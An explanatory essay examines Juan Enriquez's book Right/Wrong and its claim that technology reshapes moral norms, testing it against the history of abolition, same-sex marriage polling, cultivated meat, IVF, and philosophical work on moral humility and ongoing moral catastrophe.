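# Juan Enriquez's Right/Wrong and the thesis that technology changes our ethics

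## The book and its argument

*Right/Wrong*, by Juan Enriquez (2020), is a book for general readers about how new technology changes moral norms, the shared standards of what people in a society may, must or must not do. Scholars call this process techno-moral change. Enriquez argues that many judgments people now hold with complete confidence will look wrong to their descendants, much as burning heretics looks wrong today. He concludes that people should judge both their contemporaries and their ancestors with more humility.

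Enriquez is a writer, a frequent TED speaker and a managing director of Excel Venture Management, a Boston venture capital firm that invests in synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) and brain research. His firm therefore has a stake in some of the fields he predicts will become morally accepted. The book grew out of that work. In a January talk, the Carnegie Council's *Right/Wrong* (2021), he recalled that audiences asked him about ethics every time he spoke about engineering life. He had expected to reply with ten principles, but six years later he had a book that he called "crazy incomplete", with no answer at the end. He wanted it to provoke debate and to make debate safer on university campuses, where he thinks one wrong phrase can condemn a person.

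*Right/Wrong* is openly unscholarly. Enriquez tells readers in the introduction that many professional ethicists will probably dislike it, and he writes in slang, jokes and capital letters. Wendell Wallach, the bioethicist who hosted the Carnegie Council talk, said he had not once seen the words "consequentialism" (judging acts by their results) or "deontology" (judging them by duties) in the book. Leah Henrickson found in a review that Enriquez draws mainly on news, magazine and journal articles and engages with analytical sources mostly in the endnotes.

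Right/Wrong has seven chapters and a postscript, and is under 250 pages long. Enriquez starts with sex, reproduction and the redesign of bodies and brains, then turns to the climate, capitalism, the treatment of animals and gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild population). He next discusses the teachers and preachers who taught earlier generations the wrong things, and the permanence of what people post online. Chapter 5, "Why Don't We Fix It?", deals with wrongs that persist, and Chapter 6 with present practices that he expects later generations to condemn, including border policy and war profiteering. The last chapter is titled "Conclusion?", and the postscript covers China, artificial intelligence, pandemics and contact with extraterrestrials.

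### The argument in steps

Enriquez never sets the argument out formally. He gave the Carnegie Council three premises, and the introduction supplies the rest. Put together, they come to this:

1. People in the past were sure that they knew right from wrong, and they were often mistaken. The Aztecs sacrificed human beings with the full approval of law and religion, and Parisians bought food and postcards at public beheadings.
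2. Moral norms change over time, so a person who meets every standard of the day may still fall foul of later ones.
3. Technology drives much of that change.
4. Technology is advancing at an exponential rate.
5. Moral norms are therefore changing at an exponential rate too, or may begin to.
6. Some of our own certainties will therefore probably look wrong to our descendants, perhaps soon.
7. We should therefore judge with humility and forgiveness. Humility here means holding one's moral judgments open to correction, and judging past people in the light of their upbringing and the options they had.

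The argument depends mostly on the claims that people in the past were confidently wrong and that norms keep changing. Anyone who accepts both has a reason to doubt that the present generation is the first to get everything right, whatever causes the change and however slow it is. The claims about technology offer an explanation for why norms change, and suggest that the practices most at risk of later condemnation are those for which engineers are now building a substitute. The claim about speed adds urgency, because if norms change within a few years, people will be judged by their old posts during their own careers.

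### How technology moves a norm

In *Right/Wrong*, Enriquez argues that technology changes ethics mainly by providing cheap alternatives to harmful practices. At first, a harmful practice supplies something people want, and every substitute is scarce or expensive. A few people refuse to take part and accept the sacrifice, but most go along. Then a new technology makes a substitute cheaper, and people switch, largely because it is "faster, better, cheaper", as Enriquez likes to put it. Once they have switched, they can condemn the old practice without giving anything up, and condemnation spreads. The harshest judges are those who grew up with the substitute. The practice looks inexcusable to them because they never had to choose when substitutes were scarce or expensive.

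Clean energy is his clearest case. As renewable power becomes cheaper than coal and oil, Enriquez expects the next generations to keep their way of life without burning much carbon, and then to ask, from a "smug position", how anyone could have warmed the planet as we did. In Science Friday's June 2021 radio interview *How Might Technology Shift Our Morality?*, he said that wind and solar power were already cheaper than coal and would become cheaper than oil. Speaking earlier to the Carnegie Council, he made an exception for aviation and a couple of other uses. He also imagined descendants who rank oil burners below the whalers who hunted whales nearly to extinction to light their houses. In his view, all this gives the context in which people burned these fuels but does not excuse it.

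The falling prices in this example are on record, but the retrospective fury is a forecast. Many people also thought burning carbon was wrong while coal was still cheaper than solar power. Enriquez acknowledges this when he praises the "incredibly brave" early adopters who run ahead of everybody else. The moral objection therefore cannot come from price, though price may explain when a minority view spreads to the majority, as acting on it becomes affordable.

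It is also unclear what people are thinking when they switch. On a generous reading, they had misgivings all along and the cheap substitute lets them act on them. Enriquez usually writes as if this were so, as when he says that labour-saving machines may let people "afford to be more generous" (Enriquez's own five-point summary of the book). On a less flattering reading, found in getAbstract's summary of *Right/Wrong*, people who want a convenient new thing "bend their ethics to feel good about using it". Henrickson quotes a line from the book that fits either reading: "Cheap, easy, convenient, often trumps ethical". The first reading gives some reason to expect moral improvement, but on the second, a cheap and harmful technology should change norms just as easily as a cheap and decent one.

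Enriquez's second route from technology to ethics is through the media. Television, film, travel and the internet introduce people to strangers, who then become harder to treat as "the other". He explains the change in attitudes to homosexuality this way. He makes a similar point about phone cameras, telling the Carnegie Council that the reaction to George Floyd's death would never have been as strong without them. Here technology changes whom people know and what they have seen, which has little to do with price and doesn't require a substitute for anything.

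His favourite thought experiment fits neither route very well. He imagines bringing his grandparents, aged twenty, to a modern dinner table and telling them that people can now reliably have sex without conceiving, conceive without touching, and use frozen embryos to have twins born decades apart. They would have called all of it wrong. Here new practices became acceptable without an old one falling into disgrace. But a new option can later expose people to blame for not using it. Enriquez pictures grandchildren with cancer asking why their "primitive" parents did not edit the dangerous genes out of the embryo, though he said in 2021 that gene editing was nowhere near precise or safe enough for this.

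### Where costs do not fall

Enriquez accepts that if cheap alternatives change norms, then norms should persist where alternatives remain expensive. He expects unethical practices to linger, even after people have clearly identified them, where technology does not lower costs, options do not multiply, and there is no great social pressure to right the wrong. To explain why some costs do not fall, he cites the economist William Baumol's "cost disease", the tendency of costs to rise in labour-heavy services whose productivity grows slowly.

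Suppose a factory worker earns $20 an hour and makes ten shirts an hour, so each shirt costs $2 in labour. A teacher also earns $20 an hour and gives one lesson an hour. Better machines then double the factory worker's output, and the wage doubles with it, so a shirt still costs $2 in labour. The teacher still gives one lesson an hour, but the school must now pay about $40 or lose the teacher to the factory. The same lesson now costs twice as much. In *The Cost Disease*, Baumol discusses American health care and college tuition in these terms.

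Enriquez opens chapter 5 with a section on the cost disease, followed by one on mass incarceration. According to getAbstract, he applies the idea to health care, education and even freedom: Americans who cannot afford treatment may die or go bankrupt, and those who cannot afford a good lawyer run a serious risk of prison. In this account, society's ethics will not change these industries until someone finds a way to deliver the same services faster, better and cheaper.

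The cost disease explains less of this than it seems to. In the example above, an hour of factory work buys one lesson both before and after the machines improve. Lessons become more expensive relative to shirts, but no less affordable, provided that wages rise across the board. This is roughly why the economist Alex Tabarrok, in *Prices Are Too Damn High*, can discuss the effect as a possible blessing in disguise. It does hurt people whose wages have not kept up, such as the poor defendant without a lawyer, but the problem then comes from how income is distributed as well as from the technology.

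Prisons are an even harder case for the theory. Guarding people is labour-intensive, so the cost disease should make imprisonment more expensive over time and push a cost-conscious society away from it. *Mass Incarceration Doesn't Pay* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2016) reported that two leading economists who often disagree had jointly argued that year that mass incarceration in the United States fails financially as well as socially. According to getAbstract's summary, American health care money also goes to expensive treatment when prevention would be much cheaper. In both cases the country seems to have a cheaper and more decent option already, but does not take it. The summary's phrase for the prison case, an "enforcement-incarceration economy", suggests a different explanation, that some people earn their living from the present arrangement.

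Enriquez makes a similar argument about food. He points out that the world now produces more than enough calories for everyone, so scarcity is no longer a "fig leaf" for those who keep too much. People still starve, and he concludes that the problem has moved from availability to distribution. That conclusion is reasonable, but it also means that a technology can remove the excuse for a wrong without ending the wrong itself.

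### From exponential technology to exponential ethics

Enriquez makes the introduction's boldest claim when he observes that we live in an age of exponentially changing technologies and concludes: "Ergo, we are in an age of exponentially changing ethics." A few months later, at the Carnegie Council, he said more tentatively that notions of right and wrong "may begin to change at exponential rates". The April 2021 announcement of another talk, the MIT Media Lab's *You are RIGHT! Right?* (2021), left out exponential change in ethics and listed three "certainties": that ethics changes, that technology alters it, and that technology moves at exponential rates.

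The caution was wise, because a claim of exponential change needs a quantity that multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. Solar power has an obvious one, the price per unit of energy. Enriquez offers no comparable measure for ethics, such as the number of norms a society reverses each decade or the years majority opinion takes to flip. His two most prominent cases also don't show a clear acceleration. By his own account, most countries outlawed slavery within a few decades, and American opinion on same-sex marriage took two decades to change.

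Enriquez's mechanism also doesn't imply that ethical change accelerates. Norms should move when a decent substitute for an old practice becomes competitive. Suppose the price of every such substitute halves every five years. A substitute that starts at 8 times the price of the old practice matches it after 15 years, one that starts at 64 times matches it after 30, and one that starts at 512 times matches it after 45. Prices fall exponentially, but substitutes become competitive at a steady rate of one every 15 years. That rate would keep rising only if the halving time kept shrinking, or if inventors kept starting work on more substitutes at once. Either could be true, but showing it would take a separate argument.

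Norms also take time to change after a cheap substitute appears. In a passage quoted by getAbstract, Enriquez writes that awareness of a wrong tends to "dawn gradually, spread slowly", and that new laws take a long time after that. Henrickson quotes him as saying that "[t]echnology is far ahead of ethics". Both remarks are plausible, but they fit poorly with the idea that ethics keeps pace with technology. So does his chapter on the cost disease, which covers whole areas of life in which he expects little change.

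Some norms do change very quickly, but rapid technological change need not be the cause. In *Growing Outrage*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the example of sexual harassment to describe how people hide their real views and experiences while a norm forbids them to speak, then disclose them once the norm weakens. To an outside observer, opinion seems to change almost overnight, though much of the change is in what people are willing to say. A social network may speed up the disclosure, but the hidden opinions already existed, and the process need not get faster from one decade to the next.

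A more modest claim still holds, and it is enough to support Enriquez's warning. When a decent alternative is quickly getting cheaper, a norm may change within one lifetime, and people who follow it today may live to be judged for it by their grandchildren.

### Change for the better

Enriquez writes of the shift in what people take to be right, "In most cases, this is a good thing." He thinks that people now hold themselves to higher standards than their ancestors did, and that technology has helped more often than not by making people richer and giving them more choices. Asked at the Carnegie Council how optimistic he was, he said he does not think every technology leads to a better outcome, and he named autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons as grave dangers. But he had also said that he would hibernate for a hundred years if he could do so safely, because he expects the world to be better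 when he wakes.

Enriquez also denies being a moral relativist, someone who thinks right and wrong depend on a society's standards and that no standards are correct for everyone. He writes that there is "a clear difference between Right and Wrong", and that societies need time, and often new technological options, to discover it. He needs a view like this to call the change in ethics an improvement or to call earlier generations mistaken. A relativist could say that Aztec human sacrifice violated our standards but not those of the Aztecs, and that their only real mistake was the factual belief that the sun depended on it.

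## Whether technology caused the moral changes he describes

Slavery is Enriquez's largest historical example. He asks why nearly every civilisation tolerated it for thousands of years, and why most countries then outlawed it within a few decades. In his Carnegie Council talk, he gave part of the credit to "incredibly brave abolitionists" such as Harriet Tubman and Harriet Beecher Stowe. But he added that it "may not be a complete coincidence" that slavery and serfdom began to disappear when people started using energy on a large scale. In his view, fuel and engines gave societies a new alternative to forced labour, though this does not excuse slave owners. Nikiforuk, in *The Energy of Slaves*, similarly treats coal and oil as an "invisible ally" of the abolition movement.

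### Slavery and fossil energy

Enriquez says a barrel of oil contains five to ten years of human labour, which is about right as a statement about energy. A barrel holds roughly 1,700 kilowatt-hours. A person doing steady manual work delivers about 75 watts, or 0.6 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day. The barrel therefore holds as much energy as 2,800 days of work, or a little over nine years at 300 working days a year.

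However, the worker's 0.6 kilowatt-hours is useful work, while an engine loses most of the oil's energy as heat. If the engine turns 30% of the energy into motion, the barrel yields 510 kilowatt-hours, or 850 days of work. That is just under three years, which is still a lot of labour for the price of a barrel.

But a barrel of oil replaces a labourer only if there is a machine that can do the same work. Nineteenth-century engines could not cut cane or pick cotton, so planters needed people to do it. Most American cotton growers still relied on hand-picking in the 1940s, some eighty years after abolition. Enriquez also compares an airliner's two engines to 320,000 rowers on Viking ships, whom he describes in his five-point summary as manacled prisoners. Viking crews were mostly free men, however, so a society could depend on muscle power without enslaving the people who supplied it.

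The dates are also a problem. Britain outlawed the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed the act ending slavery in most of its empire. The American oil industry began only in 1859, with a well in Pennsylvania. Coal is a better candidate, and Enriquez sometimes speaks of "energy" in general. But fossil fuels already supplied about half of all energy in England and Wales by 1700 and almost 80% by 1800, according to figures cited in *Slave ownership and fossil fuel usage* (Rönnbäck, 2013). British merchants greatly expanded the slave trade over the same period. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people won their freedom by revolt in the 1790s, when the sugar economy there used hardly any steam power.

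Mouhot (2010) makes a more careful version of the argument in *Past connections and present similarities in slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*. Mouhot thinks steam power helped abolition mainly by changing how people thought about work. James Watt's engines began to drive factory machinery in the 1780s, just as the British anti-slavery movement was starting, and people of all classes began to imagine a future in which machines did the unpleasant jobs. In 1789 one activist proposed a public subscription to buy steam engines that would replace slaves. Mouhot adds that industrial growth left people better fed and more sensitive to the suffering of others, that new techniques helped spread abolitionist pamphlets, and that industry helped the North win the American Civil War.

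Yet Mouhot rejects the claim that machines took the place of slaves in the nineteenth century, because the machines were not advanced enough and steam-powered industry grew up in different places from the plantations. After a quick search of British and American debates, Mouhot also concluded that abolitionists do not seem to have cited machines in their arguments. Machines may still plausibly have influenced people's imagination, but that influence is hard to measure. Rönnbäck objects that nobody knows how widespread the idea of replacing slaves with machines was, and that employers in Britain and elsewhere kept using various forms of coerced labour long after industrialisation began.

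Rönnbäck prefers the Nieboer-Domar hypothesis, which explains slavery by the availability of land. Where land is plentiful and cheap, free people can farm for themselves, so landowners must offer high wages to attract them. Those wages may wipe out the profit, which gives landowners a strong incentive to force people to work instead. Where land is scarce, people need jobs and the incentive weakens. The Americas had plenty of land, which also supplied wood and water power, so slavery flourished there without any shortage of energy. Britain had little land to spare, which encouraged it to burn coal and also made free workers easier to find. Coal and free labour could therefore occur together without one causing the other. Critics consider the hypothesis too simple to explain slavery by itself, and Rönnbäck accepts that it does not fit slavery today.

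Rönnbäck also compared 83 modern countries and found no significant relationship between energy production per person and the estimated rate of slavery. The result is weak evidence on its own, because the slavery figures are rough guesses and the model explained only about a tenth of the variation. Still, it does not support the idea that a lack of energy leads to slavery.

### The cotton gin

Wendell Wallach raised a more direct objection at the Carnegie Council. He said that American slavery was about to become uneconomic when Eli Whitney invented the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibres from their seeds. The gin made slaves valuable again. Census takers counted about 700,000 enslaved people in the United States in 1790, shortly before the invention, and nearly four million in 1860.

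Enriquez concedes in reply that not every technology leads to a better outcome, but that doesn't explain why one machine would end slavery and another extend it.

The explanation probably lies in which task the machine performs. Cleaning cotton by hand was so slow that it limited how much a planter could profitably grow. The gin removed that limit, and planters then wanted more people for the planting and picking that no machine could do. A mechanical picker would have had the opposite effect, because it would have done the work planters needed enslaved people for. Mouhot gives two similar examples. Steam-powered sugar mills made enslaved workers in Cuba more productive and abolition there more difficult, while steam-powered textile mills in Britain increased the demand for cotton from the American South. A labour-saving machine can increase the total demand for labour if lower prices lead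 people to buy much more of the product.

In Enriquez's wider theory, cheap alternatives let people give up harmful practices. The theory also predicts that people will defend a harmful practice more fiercely when technology makes it cheaper or more profitable, as many Southern politicians did with slavery when cotton boomed.

### Profit and protest in British abolition

Historians have argued for decades about whether economics or moral protest ended British slavery. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that the sugar islands were in decline because a century of growing cane had exhausted the soil, and that Britain gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Drescher countered in *Econocide* (1977) that British slavery was at the height of its potential in 1807, and that a mass public campaign forced Parliament to act against the country's economic interests.

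Drescher has largely won this argument. After a decade of debate, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books concluded that *Econocide* had undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis. The historian Kenneth Morgan reports that later research has rejected the idea that economic decline caused abolition, because the British Caribbean colonies profited considerably during the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Historians still debate the planters' fortunes, however. In the introduction to a collection of newer research, Petley dates their difficulties from the 1780s.

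Williams would support Enriquez in giving abolition an economic cause, but that cause is falling profits, not a new machine to do the slaves' work. If Drescher is right, the British condemned the slave trade while it was still profitable and before anyone had a cheap substitute for slave labor. On Enriquez's account, mass condemnation should come after the substitute.

The history of abolition supports Enriquez on one point, which is that how much people stood to lose affected who objected to slavery and how the law changed. Most of the people who signed petitions against slavery owned no slaves, so they had little to lose by condemning it. In 1833 Parliament also eased the planters' losses with £20 million in compensation, which went to the owners and not to the people they had enslaved. But most Britons had never owned slaves, and it still took a political campaign to get them to oppose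 slavery.

### Same-sex marriage

Enriquez has a stronger case on same-sex marriage, where the change is recent and pollsters have measured it. He told the Carnegie Council that two-thirds of Americans opposed it in 1997 and two-thirds supported it by 2017. Polling from Gallup (2025) roughly matches his figures. Support was 27% in 1996 and 42% in 2004, first reached a majority in 2011, and was 61% in 2016.

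Enriquez argues, in a line from *Right/Wrong* that Henrickson quotes, that technology, "especially social networks, TV, and movies, drove a rapid ethical transition". Social networks cannot explain the start of that transition. Support rose 44 points between 1996 and its peak, and it had already risen 15 of them by the time Facebook opened in 2004, initially for students at one university.

The evidence for television's influence is stronger. In the dissertation *Changing Media, Changing Minds*, the political scientist Jeremiah Garretson used two decades of survey data to study why American opinion became more liberal in the 1990s and not earlier. Garretson found two main causes. The parties had divided over gay rights by the 1992 presidential campaign, and gay characters became more common on television in the middle of the decade. In an experiment, people who saw gay men and lesbians in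 the media became more liberal in their attitudes, which supported the second finding. This helps Enriquez's case because an experiment can separate the effect of watching from the kind of person who chooses to watch, although party politics remains the other half of Garretson's explanation.

Free expression seems to matter as well as communication technology. In *Getting the Message Out*, Ayoub and Garretson compared countries and found that more liberal attitudes among young people were associated with both the reach of the mass media and press freedom. A government that controls broadcasting can keep gay people off television even if every home has a set.

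In a 2013 Pew survey of 1,501 American adults, reported in Pacific Standard's *Why Are So Many People Changing Their Mind About Same-Sex Marriage?*, 14% said they had moved from opposing same-sex marriage to supporting it, and only 2% had moved the other way. The most common reason, given by about a third of the new supporters, or only about 70 people, was knowing someone gay. But people are not always good at identifying what influenced them. If a sitcom made a cousin feel safe enough to come out, and that changed their mind, few are likely to credit the sitcom.

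New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that 28% of supporters of same-sex marriage in the same survey said they had changed their minds. Most of the rest presumably had never opposed it, or did not remember doing so. Part of the shift therefore probably came from younger people reaching adulthood with different views.

Henrickson calls Enriquez's treatment of the subject "reductionist" because it neglects changes in law, religious doctrine and school curricula. That criticism fits the passage she quotes, but it is less fair to his Carnegie Council talk, where he also mentioned schools, international exchanges and the gay men who organised and spoke out during the AIDS crisis. His own story also supports Henrickson's point, since his views changed more through moving between countries and meeting people than through any device. He says that his Jesuit school in Mexico raised him to be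 "a little bigot", and that exposure to American education and society changed him.

In a later book, Garretson writes that politicians, television and personal contact have all made attitudes more liberal, and that each also responds to public opinion. This makes a single root cause very hard to isolate. Television probably caused a substantial share of the change, but nobody has shown that it caused most of it.

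Since 2023, opinion has moved the other way. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts support at 65% in May 2026, down from 71% in 2022 and 2023. Support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% among Republicans but stayed at 87% among Democrats. Americans still had phones, televisions and gay relatives throughout those years, so losing them does not explain the fall. A fall concentrated in one party suggests that political leaders can partly reverse a change that technology helped bring about, though social media may also have helped them do it.

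### Meat as a forecast

An author explaining the past can choose examples that fit his thesis, so Enriquez's forecast about meat is a useful test. He expects cheap substitutes to turn many people vegetarian, or nearly so, and to make steakhouses look barbaric. In 2021 he told Science Friday that Fourth of July barbecues could be "really, really controversial in 20 years", so the forecast can be checked in about 2041.

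His evidence is a dramatic fall in the price of a "synthetic" burger, but the numbers change with each telling:

| Where he gave the prices | 2013 | 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-point summary | $230,000 | $30 | $3 |
| Carnegie Council | $380,000 | $30 | $9 |
| Science Friday | $320,000 | $30 | $7 |

The Science Friday figure for 2013 is the closest. Mark Post's team at Maastricht University grew that burger from cow cells for about €250,000, or roughly $330,000 at the time. Meat grown this way from animal cells, without slaughter, is called cultivated meat.

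The latest prices cannot be for the same product as the first. Cultivated meat was first sold commercially in Singapore in December 2020, and it was chicken. American regulators did not clear any for sale until 2023. Yet Enriquez said in early 2021 that the $9 burger was on sale at Whole Foods, and he immediately went on to mention Burger King's "impossible" burgers, which are made from plants. His series therefore starts with the cost of a laboratory prototype and ends with the shop price of a soy patty, so it provides almost no evidence of how quickly cultivated meat is getting cheaper.

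Cultivated meat remained expensive and rare in 2025. One product sold frozen at a Singapore butcher's in 2024 cost S$7.20 for 120 grams and contained only 3% cultivated chicken, with plant protein making up most of the rest. In the United States, a few restaurants served small amounts. Italy banned its sale in 2023, and by the end of 2025 Florida, Alabama, Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska had done the same, while Indiana and Texas had banned it for two years. Enriquez's mechanism depends on a better substitute being allowed to compete, but these legislators banned cultivated meat before it was cheap enough to compete on price.

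Plant-based meat has been widely available for longer, but it has not started a moral shift either. The Good Food Institute, a non-profit that promotes alternatives to meat, reported that American retail sales of plant-based meat fell by 7% in 2024. In a 2023 Gallup poll, 4% of Americans called themselves vegetarian, down from 6% in 1999, and 1% called themselves vegan.

None of this refutes the forecast, because Enriquez predicts condemnation once substitutes are "faster, better, cheaper", and most still cost more than ordinary meat. A real test would require cultivated beef to match the price and taste of a steak for several years. If most people then ate it and still saw nothing wrong with slaughter, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

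### IVF and embryo editing

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body, is one of Enriquez's better examples. People could not form a settled view of it before it existed, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. By 2024, 82% of Americans told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable, but only 49% in the same poll approved of destroying the spare embryos it often produces. Technology plainly started this change, but low cost had less to do with it, since a single cycle in the United States still costs many thousands of dollars.

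Enriquez expects embryo editing to follow the same course and become mainstream. He also imagines that our descendants will think it was reckless to carry a baby inside the body when an artificial womb would have been safer. Editing is still far from accepted. A Chinese court jailed the scientist who made the first gene-edited babies, and since late 2015 Congress has used its budget laws to stop American regulators from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Public opinion is less negative than the law suggests. When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2021 about editing to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease, 30% thought it a good idea for society, 30% thought it a bad idea, and 39% were unsure. If editing proved safe, it could well win over many of the undecided, as IVF did.

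### A fuller list of mechanisms

These cases involve several kinds of influence that Enriquez tends to run together. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, separate six ways in which technology changes moral beliefs and practices. They leave open whether the moral truth itself ever changes. Enriquez touches on all six, but unevenly:

| What technology changes | Example from Danaher and Sætra | Where Enriquez uses it |
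|---|---|---|
| The options people have | Ventilators preserve organs after brain death | IVF, frozen embryos, embryo editing |
| The costs of a choice | Contraception lowers the risk of pregnancy | Clean energy, meat, engines in place of slaves |
| Whom people can relate to | The internet connects distant strangers | Television and travel make outsiders familiar |
| What people in a relationship expect | Phones and email create pressure to reply | Children blame parents who did not edit their genes |
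| Who has power over whom | Cameras let states watch citizens, and citizens expose the police | Phone footage of George Floyd's death |
| How people perceive a situation | Ultrasound makes the foetus look like a separate patient | Film and television portray gay people as ordinary |

He relies most on technology changing which options people have and how hard or risky they are, and he usually describes choices becoming easier or less risky. Danaher and Sætra's contraception example fits this pattern well. By some estimates, effective methods cut the yearly risk of pregnancy from over 85% to under 5%, and sex outside marriage lost much of its stigma. But technology can also make a choice harder or riskier. A girl in a strict religious community may find it harder to break the rules in private when everyone nearby has a camera.

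Harms can also come to light late. Danaher and Sætra suggest that people began to question heavy use of carbon-based transport as they learned what it does to the air and the climate. This competes with Enriquez's account, in which condemnation spreads once clean energy is cheap. Long-haul flights help distinguish the two accounts because some people now find them morally questionable even though no cheap, clean substitute exists.

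Enriquez pays less attention to power. Danaher and Sætra describe how online price comparison weakened American car dealers, who had long relied on customers knowing very little. Salespeople became more honest as a result, without anyone needing to change their moral views. Power also helps explain why planters could defend slavery for so long and why ranching states were able to ban cultivated meat.

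He also says little about indirect effects. Danaher and Sætra cite the economist Marina Adshade's argument that contraception made sex outside marriage more acceptable and so indirectly led to more births outside marriage, because some couples did not use it and some methods failed. As such births became common, they too lost much of their stigma. A forecaster who looked only at the price and purpose of the pill would probably have predicted fewer births outside marriage.

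*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to Danaher and Sætra, adds that the moral effect of a technology depends on the concepts people use to understand it, such as "brain death" or "reproductive autonomy". Alabama's Supreme Court gave an example in 2024 when it ruled that frozen embryos count as children under a state law on wrongful death. The technology had not changed, but several clinics suspended IVF until the legislature gave them legal protection a few weeks later.

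## Whether humility follows, and what reviewers said

Enriquez argues for humility on the grounds that people in the past were confidently wrong and we are unlikely to be the exception. This argument doesn't depend on technology, so doubts about whether technology ended slavery or changed opinion on marriage don't weaken it.

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015) had already put the argument more carefully in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*. Williams argues that we (mainly Americans and other liberal Westerners) are probably in the middle of a moral catastrophe without knowing it. Williams defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society share responsibility. Slavery qualifies, and Williams thinks the blame extends to Americans who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

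Williams argues for this partly by induction. The Romans prided themselves on being civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still kept slaves and crucified people. They had made real progress but could not see how much remained to be made. Williams adds that if a generation ever does free itself of moral error, its parents will probably have come close to doing so, but Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

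The rest of the case is arithmetic. Suppose you are 95% sure that each of fifteen practices, such as legal abortion or the high rate of imprisonment, is not a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen questions are independent, your confidence that none of them is a catastrophe should be 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46%. You should then think that at least one probably is.

That result depends on how confident we are in each practice and on whether the errors are independent. At 99% confidence in each practice, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 14%. If a single underlying mistake would make all fifteen practices wrong together, the chance at 95% confidence could be as low as 5%. Williams points out that some errors instead exclude each other, since we cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen errors excluded one another, the chance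 would rise to 75%.

So the 46% is an illustration, not an estimate. But Williams thinks a full list would be much longer than fifteen, and this is easy to believe given how many ways there are to be wrong just about who has moral standing. If human foetuses have moral standing, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If pigs are even a hundredth as conscious as people, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then slaughtering a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe of similar size. If neither matters, about a million women a year may be disrupting their lives to continue accidental pregnancies because their culture wrongly taught them to.

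### What to do about an unknown wrong

Enriquez mostly wants people to change their attitude. He told Science Friday that the rules keep changing, so people should keep questioning themselves, listen to those who disagree, and be a little more humble and forgiving.

Williams has little to say about forgiveness. In Williams's view, a Nazi who sincerely believed he was improving the world might deserve less punishment, but his life was still a moral failure. Williams also doesn't think caution will protect us, since on many questions we could make a catastrophic mistake in either direction. A country may be fighting too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants. Williams concludes that society should try to discover its mistakes sooner and make itself easier to reform.

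Discovering moral mistakes takes science and engineering as well as ethics. To stop wrongly killing dolphins, people might need to learn that killing self-aware animals is wrong, that dolphins are self-aware, that certain nets kill them, and how to feed everyone without those nets. The last of these is Enriquez's cheap substitute, but Williams treats it as only one of the things we need to find out. He thinks the search could justify sacrifices as large as those made in a war, possibly including a lower standard of living and less privacy.

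Making society easier to reform means saving money to pay for change and not binding one's successors. Williams cites the Corwin Amendment as an example of what to avoid, because it would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery. Congress passed it in 1861, but the states never ratified it.

This programme is much more demanding than Enriquez's, and Williams admits that some of the sacrifices might turn out to be mistakes. But it is meant to help the people we may be wronging now. Forgiving our great-grandparents does nothing for those people unless the same attitude also makes us quicker to notice and admit our own wrongs.

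### Where right and wrong come from

A change in norms does not show that anyone was mistaken. Men in many countries stopped wearing hats outdoors, but that does not mean their grandfathers were wrong to wear them. Norms can also change for the worse. Enriquez tends to predict that our descendants will condemn something and to suggest on that basis that it is wrong, but the prediction is only about their opinions, and they could be mistaken too. His argument therefore needs a fixed moral standard, as his rejection of relativism implies. Williams openly assumes one and addresses the paper to fellow moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes.

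Confidence is a poor guarantee that a society's moral judgments are right. We can use the Aztecs to show this, even though condemning them relies on the present judgments we then doubt. The apparent circularity is harmless because either we are right that human sacrifice was wrong, and a confident society made a terrible mistake, or we are wrong, and the confident society that made one is ours.

However, the induction supports only the conclusion that some of our moral judgments are wrong, and we can accept that while being very sure of most of them. If four of a person's 200 moral judgments are mistaken, a judgment picked at random is still 98% likely to be right. Histories of morality also dwell on the judgments that were reversed. People in the past were just as confident that it was wrong to murder a neighbour or betray a friend, and we still agree with them. The argument is therefore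 a reason to look hard at practices that benefit us and whose possible victims have little say, but not a reason to reopen the question of slavery.

At the Carnegie Council, Wendell Wallach asked Enriquez where his standards of right and wrong come from, since he says he is not a relativist. Enriquez answered with the Golden Rule, which he called about as close as it gets to a common rule across religions. He reasoned that everyone wants decent, respectful and just treatment, so everyone should treat others that way. He said that people's understanding of decency changes over time, but that they have become better at not seeing large groups as "the others", so the rule covers more and more people.

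The Golden Rule gives Enriquez a reason to call abolition an improvement rather than just a change, since slave owners treated people as they would never have accepted being treated themselves. By the same rule, slavery was always wrong and the engine did not make it so, which implies that the subtitle of his book, *How Technology Transforms Our Ethics*, is about what people believe and do.

The Golden Rule does not specify who counts as "others", and several of Enriquez's favourite cases depend on that. Whether eating steak or destroying a spare embryo violates the rule depends on whether cattle and embryos count. Both sides of the abortion debate can accept the rule without changing their positions. What counts as decent treatment also depends on each period's understanding, so part of the standard Enriquez treats as fixed does change. Agreement among religions is also weak evidence that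 a moral rule is true, since many of them accepted slavery too.

### Certainty and blame

Abolitionists were certain that slavery was wrong, and they were right. A slaveholder in 1850 could have answered them with much of Enriquez's advice, saying that norms change, that nobody has all the answers, and that we should listen to people who disagree. This kind of humility protects whoever is currently doing wrong. One Goodreads reader complained that the book gave far too much credit to slaveholders who had seen the horrors of slavery firsthand.

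Enriquez replies that humility makes it easier to identify the worst people. If we condemn everyone in the past alike, he told the Carnegie Council, we give the truly evil an "umbrella", because they can say that everybody did it. Judging people against the standards of their own time takes away that excuse. He would treat Elihu Yale, the merchant Yale University is named after, differently from Benjamin Franklin, though he doesn't excuse what Franklin did.

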